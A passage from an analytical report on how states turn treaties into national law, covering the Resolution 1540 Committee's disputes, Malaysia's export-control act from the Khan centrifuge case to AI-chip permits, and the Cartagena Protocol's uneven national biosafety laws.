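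Even the figure for legislation overstates progress, because a country earns points for partial laws. Only 76 countries had an export-control law that covered both goods made for nuclear use and dual-use goods, which also have civilian uses. Morocco was the only addition in two years. Albright and colleagues describe how buyers for Iran and North Korea give a false end user and route both the goods and the payment through a third country with weak controls. In Southeast Asia, which has some of the world's busiest ports, six of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN had enacted export-control laws by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

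Large companies partly make up for missing laws. The logistics group DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN staff in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. It applies common standards across all its divisions, so a parcel may get some scrutiny even where the local government has no export-control law. But traffickers can use smaller carriers, and sanctions lists identify prohibited parties rather than the pumps or alloys that need a licence.

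The index takes part of its data from the 1540 matrices, so it is not fully independent of governments' own accounts. In most cases, Albright and colleagues looked up the laws themselves, with translations from Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and other languages, which makes their legislation scores more reliable than a self-report. They had no such check for enforcement. They did not visit the countries, and much of the evidence on whether a system works, such as intelligence about smuggling networks, is secret. Interviews with experts covered a little over 60 countries.

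The index also concentrates on nuclear goods, so it is a poor guide to laws on pathogens. The institute also takes sides in its online summary, *Peddling Peril Index* (2024), which includes China and Russia among "our adversaries". Neither country made the top 50. The ranking may be right about them, but because the scoring involves expert judgement, neither government is likely to accept it as a neutral measure of how well it meets its duties under Resolution 1540.

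### Disputes in the Committee in 2025 and 2026

When the Council adopted the resolution, France told other governments that the Committee would take all its decisions unanimously and that this was their best guarantee of fair treatment. Two decades later, this rule let single members hold up the Committee's work. In August 2025, the Committee had still not adopted its programme of work for the period to January 2026, and posts in its group of experts were vacant.

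The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of that month's debate, records an open dispute over the reasons. The American delegate accused China of blocking the programme by spreading a "false narrative" about the harm that export controls do to trade. China's delegate rejected this and called for a non-discriminatory export-control order and an end to restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries. Pakistan also warned supplier groups against "cartelization". Export controls on dual-use goods do stop some civilian sales, so the complaint has substance, but it concerns the decisions of governments and supplier groups rather than the Committee, which cannot grant or refuse licences.

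The United States also accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training courses and conferences, especially if Western countries paid for them or the subject was sensitive, such as the synthesis of pathogens. Russia had recently objected to an expert attending a forum on national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Russian delegate answered that the Committee must keep strictly to its mandate, which did not include control and oversight, and that nobody should use the resolution as a pretext for interfering in a state's internal affairs. As a sponsor of the resolution in 2004, however, Russia had wanted the Committee to ensure "ongoing Council oversight" of efforts to stop illicit acquisition.

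This stems from a disagreement about how independent the experts should be. *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council, explains that the experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. The United States and some others want less supervision, while Russia wants the experts under the Committee's strict direction. Less supervision would make it easier to get laws reviewed and officials trained, but Russia's position has some historical support, since states accepted the resolution in 2004 partly because the Committee's role was so limited.

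The Committee still approved its first voluntary guide for governments in September 2025, on the export controls that paragraph 3(d) requires. Its members could therefore agree even on the subject that divided them if the text was not binding. By November, 39 states had sent the Committee voluntary action plans. The Committee also matches states that need help with those that offer it. Forty-six states and 20 organisations had made offers, but only five new requests arrived in 2025 up to mid-November. A shortage of offers is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to national laws, though some offers may not fit what a ministry needs.

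In March 2026 the Committee had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead which committee. The United States, as that month's Council president, gave the annual briefing instead. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. Members had at least agreed on a programme of work to January 2027, which the UK government said in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* "cannot be taken for granted".

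### The 2027 review

When the Council renewed the Committee's mandate in 2022, it ordered a new comprehensive review before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). The Committee agreed on the procedure in December 2025 and has begun to update the matrices. It invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

The vacancies matter because the experts update the matrices. Each of the six now covers about 32 countries, compared with 21 in a full group. South Korea has also suggested that the Committee consider whether the matrix template, which dates from 2017, still suits newer technologies. A new template might cover laws that the present one omits, but it would make the new matrices harder to compare with the old ones.

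## Malaysia's export-control law, from centrifuge parts to AI chips

On 4 October 2003, officials searched the German-owned ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held aluminium parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in wooden boxes with a Malaysian company's logo. The parts came from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Malaysian police investigated and concluded that the company had broken no law. Malaysia passed an export-control act in 2010, and since 2025 it has used that act to control AI chips.

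### The order from Dubai

The manufacturer was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had about 30 staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, and machined parts for cars and the oil industry. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, offered SCOPE a contract worth about 13 million ringgit (then $3.4 million), supposedly for oil and gas equipment. On Tahir's recommendation, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner became a full-time consultant at the factory in April 2002.

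SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes, which were not controlled goods, from a German company's Singapore subsidiary. SCOPE made 14 types of part and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished, saying this protected trade secrets. He reportedly took the computer's hard disk when he left in October 2003. The containers in Taranto held about 25,400 parts, including 2,208 casings.

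The police accepted that SCOPE's managers did not know what the parts were for. This is plausible, because Malaysia's nuclear licensing board could not identify their purpose from photographs. Taipei Times (2004) reported that up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made the parts. But the case was sensitive, because the prime minister's son controlled the Scomi group. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), a Malaysian affiliated with SCOPE helped run the network's aluminium purchases. In 2009 the United States announced sanctions on Scomi's chief executive (Surf Wiki, *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*).

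The managers had not needed a permit, regardless of what they knew. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Malaysia had to account for nuclear material such as uranium, but its Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover parts like those in the containers. Malaysia also had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that extends reporting to some nuclear equipment.

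The government detained the businessman Tahir in May 2004 under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial, and held him until 2008. His detention removed one middleman but created no rule for other manufacturers to follow.

### Six years from resolution to statute

Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliged Malaysia to control such exports but set no deadline. The government did not seem to think its own law was the main gap. In their report, the police stressed that most of the middlemen were European and argued that the German supplier should have reported the aluminium if it was a controlled item. Malaysia depends on trade, so the government probably also worried that permits would slow its ports.

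Much of the pressure came from the United States, which also offered Malaysia training and legal advice through its export-control assistance programme. The lower house passed the bill in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. The timing suggests the summit helped the bill pass, although officials must have begun drafting its 57 clauses well before then. In August 2010 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a secretariat to run the new system, according to MITI's *About Strategic Trade Secretariat*.

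### What the act controls

The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) lets the minister create a control list by order, without returning to parliament. Anyone who exports a listed item, or moves one through Malaysia to another country, needs a permit. The transit rule matters because much of the cargo in Malaysia's busy ports has neither a Malaysian seller nor a Malaysian buyer. "Export" also covers technology, so reading a controlled document to someone abroad over the telephone can require a permit.

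Brokers, who arrange deals without necessarily handling the goods, must register every year if they know or have reason to suspect that a listed item is meant for a weapons programme. A broker who only had reason to suspect this has a defence if they made all reasonable inquiries.

Under the bill's catch-all control, an exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item if the exporter knows, has reason to believe or has been told by the authorities that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The authorities can then stop the export or require a permit.

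The bill's original penalties for deliberately exporting a listed civilian-use item without a permit were a minimum of ten years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both. The minimum fine for a company was RM20 million. Even without intent, a company faced a fine of at least RM10 million, which would have taken most of SCOPE's revenue from the Dubai order. If an illegal arms export caused a death, the offender could face execution.

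Under these rules, SCOPE would have committed an offence by exporting listed parts without a permit, even if its managers believed the story about oil and gas. If the parts were unlisted, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the managers had reason to suspect their use. Tinner's habit of removing drawings might have been enough to prove this, but a court could also have accepted the explanation about trade secrets. The bill also applies to people of any nationality outside Malaysia, so Tahir's dealings would not have been exempt merely because they took place in Dubai.

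### An exporter's steps

Suppose a chip factory in Vietnam orders 20 pressure sensors from a company in Penang. Some sensors of this kind are also useful in a centrifuge plant.

1. An engineer compares the sensor's materials, range and accuracy with the entries on the control list. The system relies on self-declaration, as MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, a guide from a Malaysian business association, explains.
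2. The sales staff check whether the buyer is on the government's lists of restricted or prohibited end users, and whether the order makes sense for a chip factory. A restricted buyer requires a special permit, and exports to a prohibited one are illegal. If the sensor is unlisted but the staff suspect a weapons use, the company must give 30 days' notice.
3. If the sensor is listed, the company chooses a permit. A single-use permit covers one shipment to one country and lasts six months, according to training slides from UniSZA, a Malaysian university. Companies that want a permit for bulk or repeated exports first need an internal compliance programme, as MITI explains.
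4. The company applies with a statement of the end use. MITI shares licensing with specialist agencies, including the nuclear licensing board. The agency can demand more documents, attach conditions or refuse, and it must give reasons for a refusal.
5. Once it has the permit, the company ships the sensors and keeps a register and documents for inspectors.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong. If the engineer misreads the list, or the company wants to avoid it, nobody applies for a permit and customs officers see what looks like an ordinary box of sensors.

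### Lists from voluntary supplier groups

Most entries on Malaysia's control list came from informal groups of exporting countries. These include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Each group's members agree on lists by consensus, but no treaty requires them to, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

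Malaysia belongs to none of the four groups, but according to MITI, its list reflects the items they control, as well as Resolution 1540. Until the minister adds a new entry to a Malaysian order, the company in Penang can export the item without a permit, unless the catch-all applies. Copying the groups' lists makes it easier to trade with countries that use them, but Malaysian companies then follow technical rules on which their government had no vote.

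### The July 2025 rule on AI chips

US controls on AI chips are national policy and do not implement a treaty. They began in October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau wants to stop China from using advanced American chips for military AI. The policy can change quickly. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China.

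The United States also claims that its rules cover chips that have already left the country, but Malaysian customs officers enforce Malaysian law. On 14 July 2025 MITI therefore introduced a permit requirement for anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin or moving them through Malaysia. The requirement came a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

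MITI used the catch-all control instead of adding the chips to its control list. The directive restricts chips that may be used in activities related to weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). MITI said it was closing a gap while it considered listing the chips, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*.

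This was quick, but the legal basis looks weak. Many buyers of diverted AI chips presumably want to train or run commercial models, which the bill's definition of weapons activity does not cover. A defendant could therefore argue that the catch-all does not apply to such a sale. Listing the chips would remove this argument, because a listed item needs a permit whatever its intended use.

### Seizures and missing records

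In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with AI chips worth RM52.9 million. The paperwork described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they seized another 30 servers, worth about $12 million, which the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials did not name the destination. Customs is enforcing the permit rule, but we cannot tell from two seizures how many servers, if any, left undetected.

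A larger case became public in November 2026. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any chips had been re-exported.

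The ministry had few records to check. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose who uses them, as Teoh (2026) explains in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

The United States then tightened its own rules. From 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

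A second part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Malaysia's permit rule has no equivalent, because a chip that a Chinese company rents over the internet never leaves Malaysia.

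Later that month, the United States put seven companies on its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed. Three of the seven are in Malaysia. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects to stay away from all seven companies.

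On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The minister asked how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The request is reasonable, but Malaysia could also collect the names itself by licensing imports or making data centres report their chips and customers. In November it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

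### Whose interests the controls serve

Many developing countries share China and Pakistan's complaint that export controls restrict peaceful technology and protect suppliers' markets. In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, that criticised undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes. Most Western countries voted against it. China has since proposed its own export controls on AI technology.

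The American rule of November 2026 partly supports the complaint. Companies with their headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled while lenders waited for the American government to clarify its rules.

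Supporters of controls reply that suppliers lose sales too. Jensen Huang opposed the restrictions on AI chips while running Nvidia. The exemption can also be defended on security grounds, because American authorities can demand records more easily from an American parent company than from a foreign one.

The reply is more convincing for centrifuge parts than for AI chips. Dozens of competing supplier countries agreed on the nuclear lists, and if Malaysia had refused the order from Dubai, it would have lost one contract but nothing its industry needed. The United States alone wrote the rules for AI chips, and it exempted its own companies. Malaysia has accepted part of the American policy for commercial reasons. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in December that the country would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not agree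 to keep out Chinese investors.

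## The Cartagena Protocol and uneven national biosafety laws

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety gives the main decision to the country that receives the goods, whereas Malaysia's export-control act applies to exports. Governments adopted the protocol in January 2000 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), and 173 parties have since joined. It covers living modified organisms, which are plants, animals and microbes with a new combination of genes made by modern biotechnology. A genetically modified maize kernel counts as a living modified organism because it can grow, but flour milled from it does not.

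Modified crops can cross with local varieties or wild relatives, and in the 1990s many importing countries had neither the scientists nor the laws to judge that risk. The protocol addresses this gap through "advance informed agreement", under which an exporter may not send a modified organism for release into the environment until the importing country has received information about it and consented.

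### How a seed company gets consent

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Kenya. Both countries are parties. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), sets out these steps:

1. Brazil notifies the Kenyan authority in writing, or requires the company to do so. The notification describes the maize, its new traits and its intended use. Brazil must also have a law that requires the company's information to be accurate.
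2. Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notification. It tells the company whether it will follow its own rules, which must be consistent with the protocol, or the treaty's procedure.
3. Scientists assess the risk. They identify what the new trait could harm, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. For this maize, they would ask whether the toxin that kills pests also kills harmless insects, and whether pollen could reach local varieties. Kenya must make sure that somebody does this work, but it can require the company to carry it out and pay for it.
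4. Kenya decides within 270 days of receiving the notification. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for the company's answers do not count. Kenya must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally.
5. The company ships the seed with papers that identify it as a living modified organism, describe its traits and declare that the shipment complies with the protocol.

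The procedure applies only before the first shipment, and Kenya has to explain in its decision how later shipments will be handled. Kenya can change its decision if new scientific information appears. The company can also ask for a review based on new evidence, and Kenya then has 90 days to answer.

Two rules favour the importing country. It may refuse the seed even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain, and its failure to reply never counts as consent. The second rule protects a country whose biosafety office consists of one overworked official. But that official can also keep a product off the market for years by not replying, and the company has no way under the protocol to force a decision.

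The procedure does not apply to organisms in transit or to those going to a closed laboratory that meets the importing country's standards. The protocol does not cover medicines for people if another international agreement or organisation deals with them.

### The simpler rule for grain

The large grain exporters opposed advance informed agreement for food and animal feed because grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms, so a single cargo can contain several modified varieties. Article 11 therefore has a lighter procedure. When Brazil approves a modified maize that may be exported for food, feed or processing, it has 15 days to post the details on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's public database. Nobody has to notify Kenya before the first cargo sails, so Kenya must watch the database and decide under its own law whether to admit the maize.

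A developing country that has no national biosafety law can announce in the Protocol's database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, that it will assess the first import of each living modified organism within 270 days. Missing that deadline counts as neither consent nor refusal. The shipping papers must state that the cargo "may contain" living modified organisms and that nobody intends to release them into the environment.

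National law therefore matters even more for grain than for seed. The exporter's shipping documents cannot stop a farmer from planting a kernel that was sold as food. If the importing country wants the grain milled at the port, for example, it has to make milling a condition of import.

### Duties to legislate and to punish

Article 2 of the Cartagena Protocol requires each party to take "necessary and appropriate legal, administrative and other measures". Each party must also name at least one national authority. Under Article 25, a party must adopt measures to prevent illegal movements of modified organisms and penalise them "if appropriate". This duty to punish is weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires penal legislation.

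The same article defines an illegal movement as one that contravenes a party's domestic measures to implement the protocol. If a country has no such measures, a trader who brings in unapproved seed has arguably made no illegal movement, even under the treaty. The country could then lose a remedy, because a party affected by an illegal shipment may ask the country of origin to take it back or destroy it at its own expense.

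### More than 120 countries draft a framework

Few developing countries had biosafety laws when the protocol was adopted. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, had already supported a pilot in 18 countries in the late 1990s, including Kenya, Uganda and Tunisia, according to an evaluation by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office. Each country was to prepare a national biosafety framework, a plan that normally combines a policy, draft legislation, an application procedure, inspection arrangements and ways to consult the public.

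In June 2001 UNEP began a much larger project with GEF money to help 100 countries. So many applied that the GEF paid for two extensions, and UNEP (2006) counted 124 participants. The GEF contributed $26.1 million to the original project. Governments, UNEP and a British donor added $13.2 million across the original project and both extensions.

Watts (2017) reports in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, a review for the GEF's evaluation office, that the project took six years instead of three and a half. By its end, 98 countries had completed their frameworks, and the total later reached 123. But a 2005 evaluation had found that the project had quietly lowered its goal from having working systems in place to finishing a draft.

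The drafts varied in quality. Evaluators scored 37 of them and rated 23 at least moderately satisfactory and 14 worse than that. They also estimated how far countries had moved beyond the draft by 2016:

- 25–30% had made steady progress and were taking better decisions on modified organisms.
- 40–50% had something in place, such as a law or a national authority, but lacked regulations, procedures or support from other ministries.
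- 25–30% had taken no significant step.

If those shares apply to the 123 countries with a finished framework, only about 31 to 37 had a system close to working. The project's last internal review rated the outcome highly satisfactory, but outside reviews rated it lower. The final evaluation rated it satisfactory, and Watts lowered this to moderately satisfactory.

Countries usually needed another project to turn a draft into a working system. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* covers 15 of these projects, which ran between 2002 and 2011. According to UNEP, such projects pay for work such as expert review of draft laws, training for officials and manuals for inspectors.

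### What governments report about their laws

The most detailed count of national laws is in CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020), which compares parties' fourth national reports with their second reports, from about 2011. It covers the 93 or so parties that answered the main question both times. Of these, 51 reported that all the necessary measures were in place, seven more than before. The regional percentages correspond to these numbers of countries:

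| Region | Parties compared | Fully in place | Partly in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Africa | 30 | 9 | 17 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 51 | 36 |

The 55% in the top category probably overstates the share among all parties. In the second round, only 36% of the 143 parties that reported had all measures in place, compared with 47% in the same round among the parties included in the 2020 comparison. Governments that report reliably are evidently more likely to have passed their laws. Two years later, according to CBD, the parties noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the measures.

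The word "fully" is also the government's own judgement. The protocol's Compliance Committee, a group of experts elected by the parties, has checked some of these answers against the Clearing-House, where parties must publish their laws. CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) names seven parties that had claimed partial measures but had published either nothing or only the framework from the UNEP project. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (2016) lists two of the seven, Chad and Turkmenistan, among ten further countries that received help in an extension of the project. The seven parties may have laws they have not published, but importers and foreign seed companies can hardly comply with laws they cannot find.

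Parties are even less open about violations. According to an earlier CBD committee report, 28 parties had learned of an illegal movement of a modified organism, but 23 of them had not published this in the Clearing-House.

By June 2026, 135 parties had submitted their fifth national reports. Eighteen parties without the necessary measures had given the committee a plan for adopting them, and eight others had not submitted the plan it requested. Two of those eight, the Gambia and Somalia, now report partial measures. The committee still saw "only limited progress" on the duty to legislate. CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* shows that the review now under way takes the share of parties with measures in place from two questions in the national reports, so it will not be much harder to satisfy than the last one.

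### Money, staff and a shortage of applications

Governments often attribute missing laws to a lack of money, and the evidence partly supports them. Of the 37 countries that the GEF project's evaluators sampled, only 11 had a regular way to fund their biosafety system, while 13 had none and the rest had a partial one or did not answer. In the 2020 comparison, 94% of parties had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% said they had enough.

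Yet lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The project spent between $100,000 and $200,000 in each country, and Watts found no correlation between the amount spent and the quality of the framework. Latin America also did worse than Africa in the 2020 count, although it is richer, but this comparison is weak evidence because the Latin American group had only 13 countries.

Many governments have also had little occasion to use a biosafety law. Only 19 parties in the 2020 comparison had received a notification about an organism for release during the reporting period, and 15 had taken a decision. The reported outcomes were nine approvals (seven with conditions) and two refusals. A minister can easily postpone a bill if no company is waiting for a permit, but the delay causes trouble when a shipment arrives and there is no time left to draft a law.

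UNEP and the GEF gave countries uniform advice, issuing toolkits that took officials step by step through writing a framework. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office found the toolkits broadly consistent with the protocol. They helped countries begin, but Watts criticises the project for taking one approach to countries with very different starting points. A draft that follows an international template can satisfy the donor without having any support in parliament. The Compliance Committee also observed in 2026 that biosafety officials can help write a bill but have no control over its adoption.

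### Kenya: a working law and a cabinet ban

Kenya was the first country to sign the protocol, in May 2000, and it passed its Biosafety Act in 2009, about a decade after the pilot. The act created the National Biosafety Authority, which assesses applications one by one. By 2012 Kenya also had regulations on laboratory work, release, imports and labelling. On paper, it then had almost everything the protocol requires.

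In November 2012 Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food after a French study reported tumours in rats that had eaten modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the ban stayed. It covered all modified food at once, whereas the Biosafety Act provides for an assessment of each organism. In 2019 the government allowed farmers to grow modified cotton, so it was not hostile to the technology in general.

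President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents sued, and the High Court suspended imports within weeks. The Law Society of Kenya lost its case in the Environment and Land Court in October 2023, and the High Court dismissed the remaining petitions in November 2024. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended imports and cultivation again while it considered an appeal by the Kenyan Peasants League.

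Drought returned to Kenya in 2026. The country needs about four million tonnes of maize a year and may have to import half of it, according to *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (allAfrica, 2026), an opinion piece by the South African economist Wandile Sihlobo. He argues that Kenya's rules may keep out South African maize despite the shortage. Sihlobo is writing from the seller's country, but the problem is real because most South African maize is genetically modified.

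An importer in Nairobi could thus meet every requirement of the 2009 act and still be barred from bringing in a cargo. The protocol allows such a ban because it lets a party decide on grain imports under its own law and act before the science is certain. It is less clear whether a single ban on all modified food fits a treaty built on risk assessment, and no international body has ruled on the question.

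### Uganda: two bills and no signature

Uganda took part in the same pilot and joined the protocol in 2001. Its parliament passed a biotechnology and biosafety bill in October 2017, but President Yoweri Museveni returned it unsigned, with questions about the protection of local crop varieties and the rights of the communities that had bred them. In November 2018, parliament passed a revised bill that made developers of modified organisms liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Museveni returned that bill too, and neither became law.

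Scientists still grew modified bananas and cassava without a biosafety act, in closed trials that a national committee supervised under a general science statute from 1990. That arrangement suited public institutes that wanted to cooperate, but it gave companies no clear route to selling seed to farmers and was a weak basis for prosecuting anyone who sold seed without approval.

Uganda twice had a finished bill, so a lack of money or drafting skill cannot explain this outcome. Environmental groups, scientists and politicians disagreed about whether the country should grow these crops at all, and the biosafety bill became part of that dispute. Supporters of the technology wanted the bill because it would allow commercial planting, and many opponents fought it for the same reason, although Uganda had weaker controls without it.

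### South Africa and Tunisia

South Africa passed its Genetically Modified Organisms Act in 1997, before the treaty existed, when companies already wanted to sell modified cotton and maize there. The act requires permits, and a council of officials from several departments decides on applications with advice from scientists. South Africa joined the protocol in 2003 and later amended the act to match it. The act now includes the full text of the treaty as an annexure, which acts.co.za reproduces as *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*. Companies' duties still come from the act's permit rules.

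Seed companies in South Africa at least have an authority that has decided many applications and courts that review its decisions, even if they may dislike some of the results. In October 2024, for example, the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant Monsanto maize because officials had not properly considered whether it needed an environmental impact assessment.

Tunisia, like Kenya and Uganda, received help with a biosafety framework in the late 1990s. In June 2026, after more than 25 years of international assistance, it still had not passed the necessary law. It was one of the 18 parties with a plan for adopting the measures that Article 2 requires, and the Compliance Committee met online with its officials to ask about progress. Mauritania, another country in the pilot, has passed a biosafety law and published it in the Clearing-House, so early donor funding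 did not determine the result.

### The African Model Law on Biosafety

In 2001 the Organisation of African Unity, now the African Union, endorsed its own model biosafety law for members to copy or adapt. The Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, who had spoken for African countries in the protocol negotiations, was a leading figure behind it.

The model law is stricter than the protocol. It covers living modified organisms and also products made from them, such as flour and oil. It requires explicit approval for grain imports, so an exporter could not rely on a notice in a database. It also requires labelling and an assessment of social and economic effects. Anyone who introduces a modified organism is liable for any harm it causes, even without proof of fault.

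Supporters pointed out that Article 2 of the protocol allows parties to protect biodiversity more strictly than the treaty requires. They thought the grain rule especially was a concession to exporters. A government with few inspectors may also find it easier to make a company pay for damage than to prevent the damage. Critics, including many African crop scientists, replied that no public institute could accept unlimited liability for a field trial. The US development agency USAID funded a rival source of advice, the Program for Biosafety Systems, which favoured more permissive laws and worked with Kenya, Uganda and other countries. Ministries could therefore receive conflicting drafts from foreign and regional advisers.

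Ethiopia offers the best test of the model law, because its 2009 biosafety law was close to it. Researchers found the conditions so strict that they could not begin trials. Parliament relaxed the law in 2015, and the government approved modified cotton in 2018. Tanzania eased its liability rule for research in 2015 and planted its first trial of modified maize in 2016.

These cases support the critics' claim that the model law held back the crops, but they do not show that it held back legislation. Ethiopia passed its strict act in the same year that Kenya passed a more permissive one, and Museveni objected to Uganda's first bill largely because he thought it protected local farmers too little. Whether Ethiopia's delay was harmful or beneficial depends on one's view of the crops, though the law would have served a government that wanted time before admitting them.

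### Exporters outside the treaty

Several of the largest exporters of modified crops never joined the protocol. The United States has not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, and only parties to the convention can join the protocol. Canada and Argentina signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Australia did not sign. Brazil, another major exporter, is a party.

If the seed company in the example were American, the United States would have no treaty duty to notify Kenya or to require accurate information from the company, because the protocol defines an export as a movement from one party to another and the United States is not a party. Article 24 requires only that trade with non-parties be "consistent with the objective" of the protocol. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Cartagena Protocol does not ban that trade, so the United States has not lost its markets by staying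 out.

The American company still has to satisfy Kenyan law. A Kenyan importer cannot get approval without data on the maize, most of which only the developer has, so the company prepares the same kind of file that a Brazilian one would. If the file is false, Kenya can refuse the seed or prosecute the importer, but it may be unable to take legal action against the company. With a Brazilian exporter, Kenya could also complain to the Brazilian government, which has promised to require accurate information. But a quarter of the parties in the 2020 comparison did not legally require exporters to notify the importing country.

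Staying outside the treaty also helped exporting countries in trade disputes. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization over the European Union's delays in approving modified crops. In 2006 the panel held that it did not have to consider the protocol, because the treaty did not bind the three countries.

An importing country with no biosafety law is therefore most exposed when the seller comes from a non-party, because neither government has to check the shipment. A country with a law can apply it to goods from anywhere, if customs officers recognise them. In July 2026 Kenya's National Biosafety Authority told the tax authority and the plant health inspectorate that every modified organism entering the country needs its clearance under the 2009 act (allAfrica, *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance*, 2026). The biosafety authority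 had also identified the customs codes of the products concerned, so that officers could spot them at the border.

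## Model laws and legislative checklists

A ministry writing an implementing law can usually get help from treaty organisations, research groups and donor governments. They offer model laws, such as the African Model Law on Biosafety, along with checklists, guides and collections of existing laws. Some will also read a country's draft and suggest changes.

### Kinds of drafting help

A model law saves the ministry the most work. *The UN Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1994), from the Commonwealth, contains a complete act with explanatory notes and came out three years before the convention took effect. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments implement treaties, has written a sample act for the Biological Weapons Convention. VERTIC (2019) reported that Lebanese officials discussed this act at a drafting workshop.

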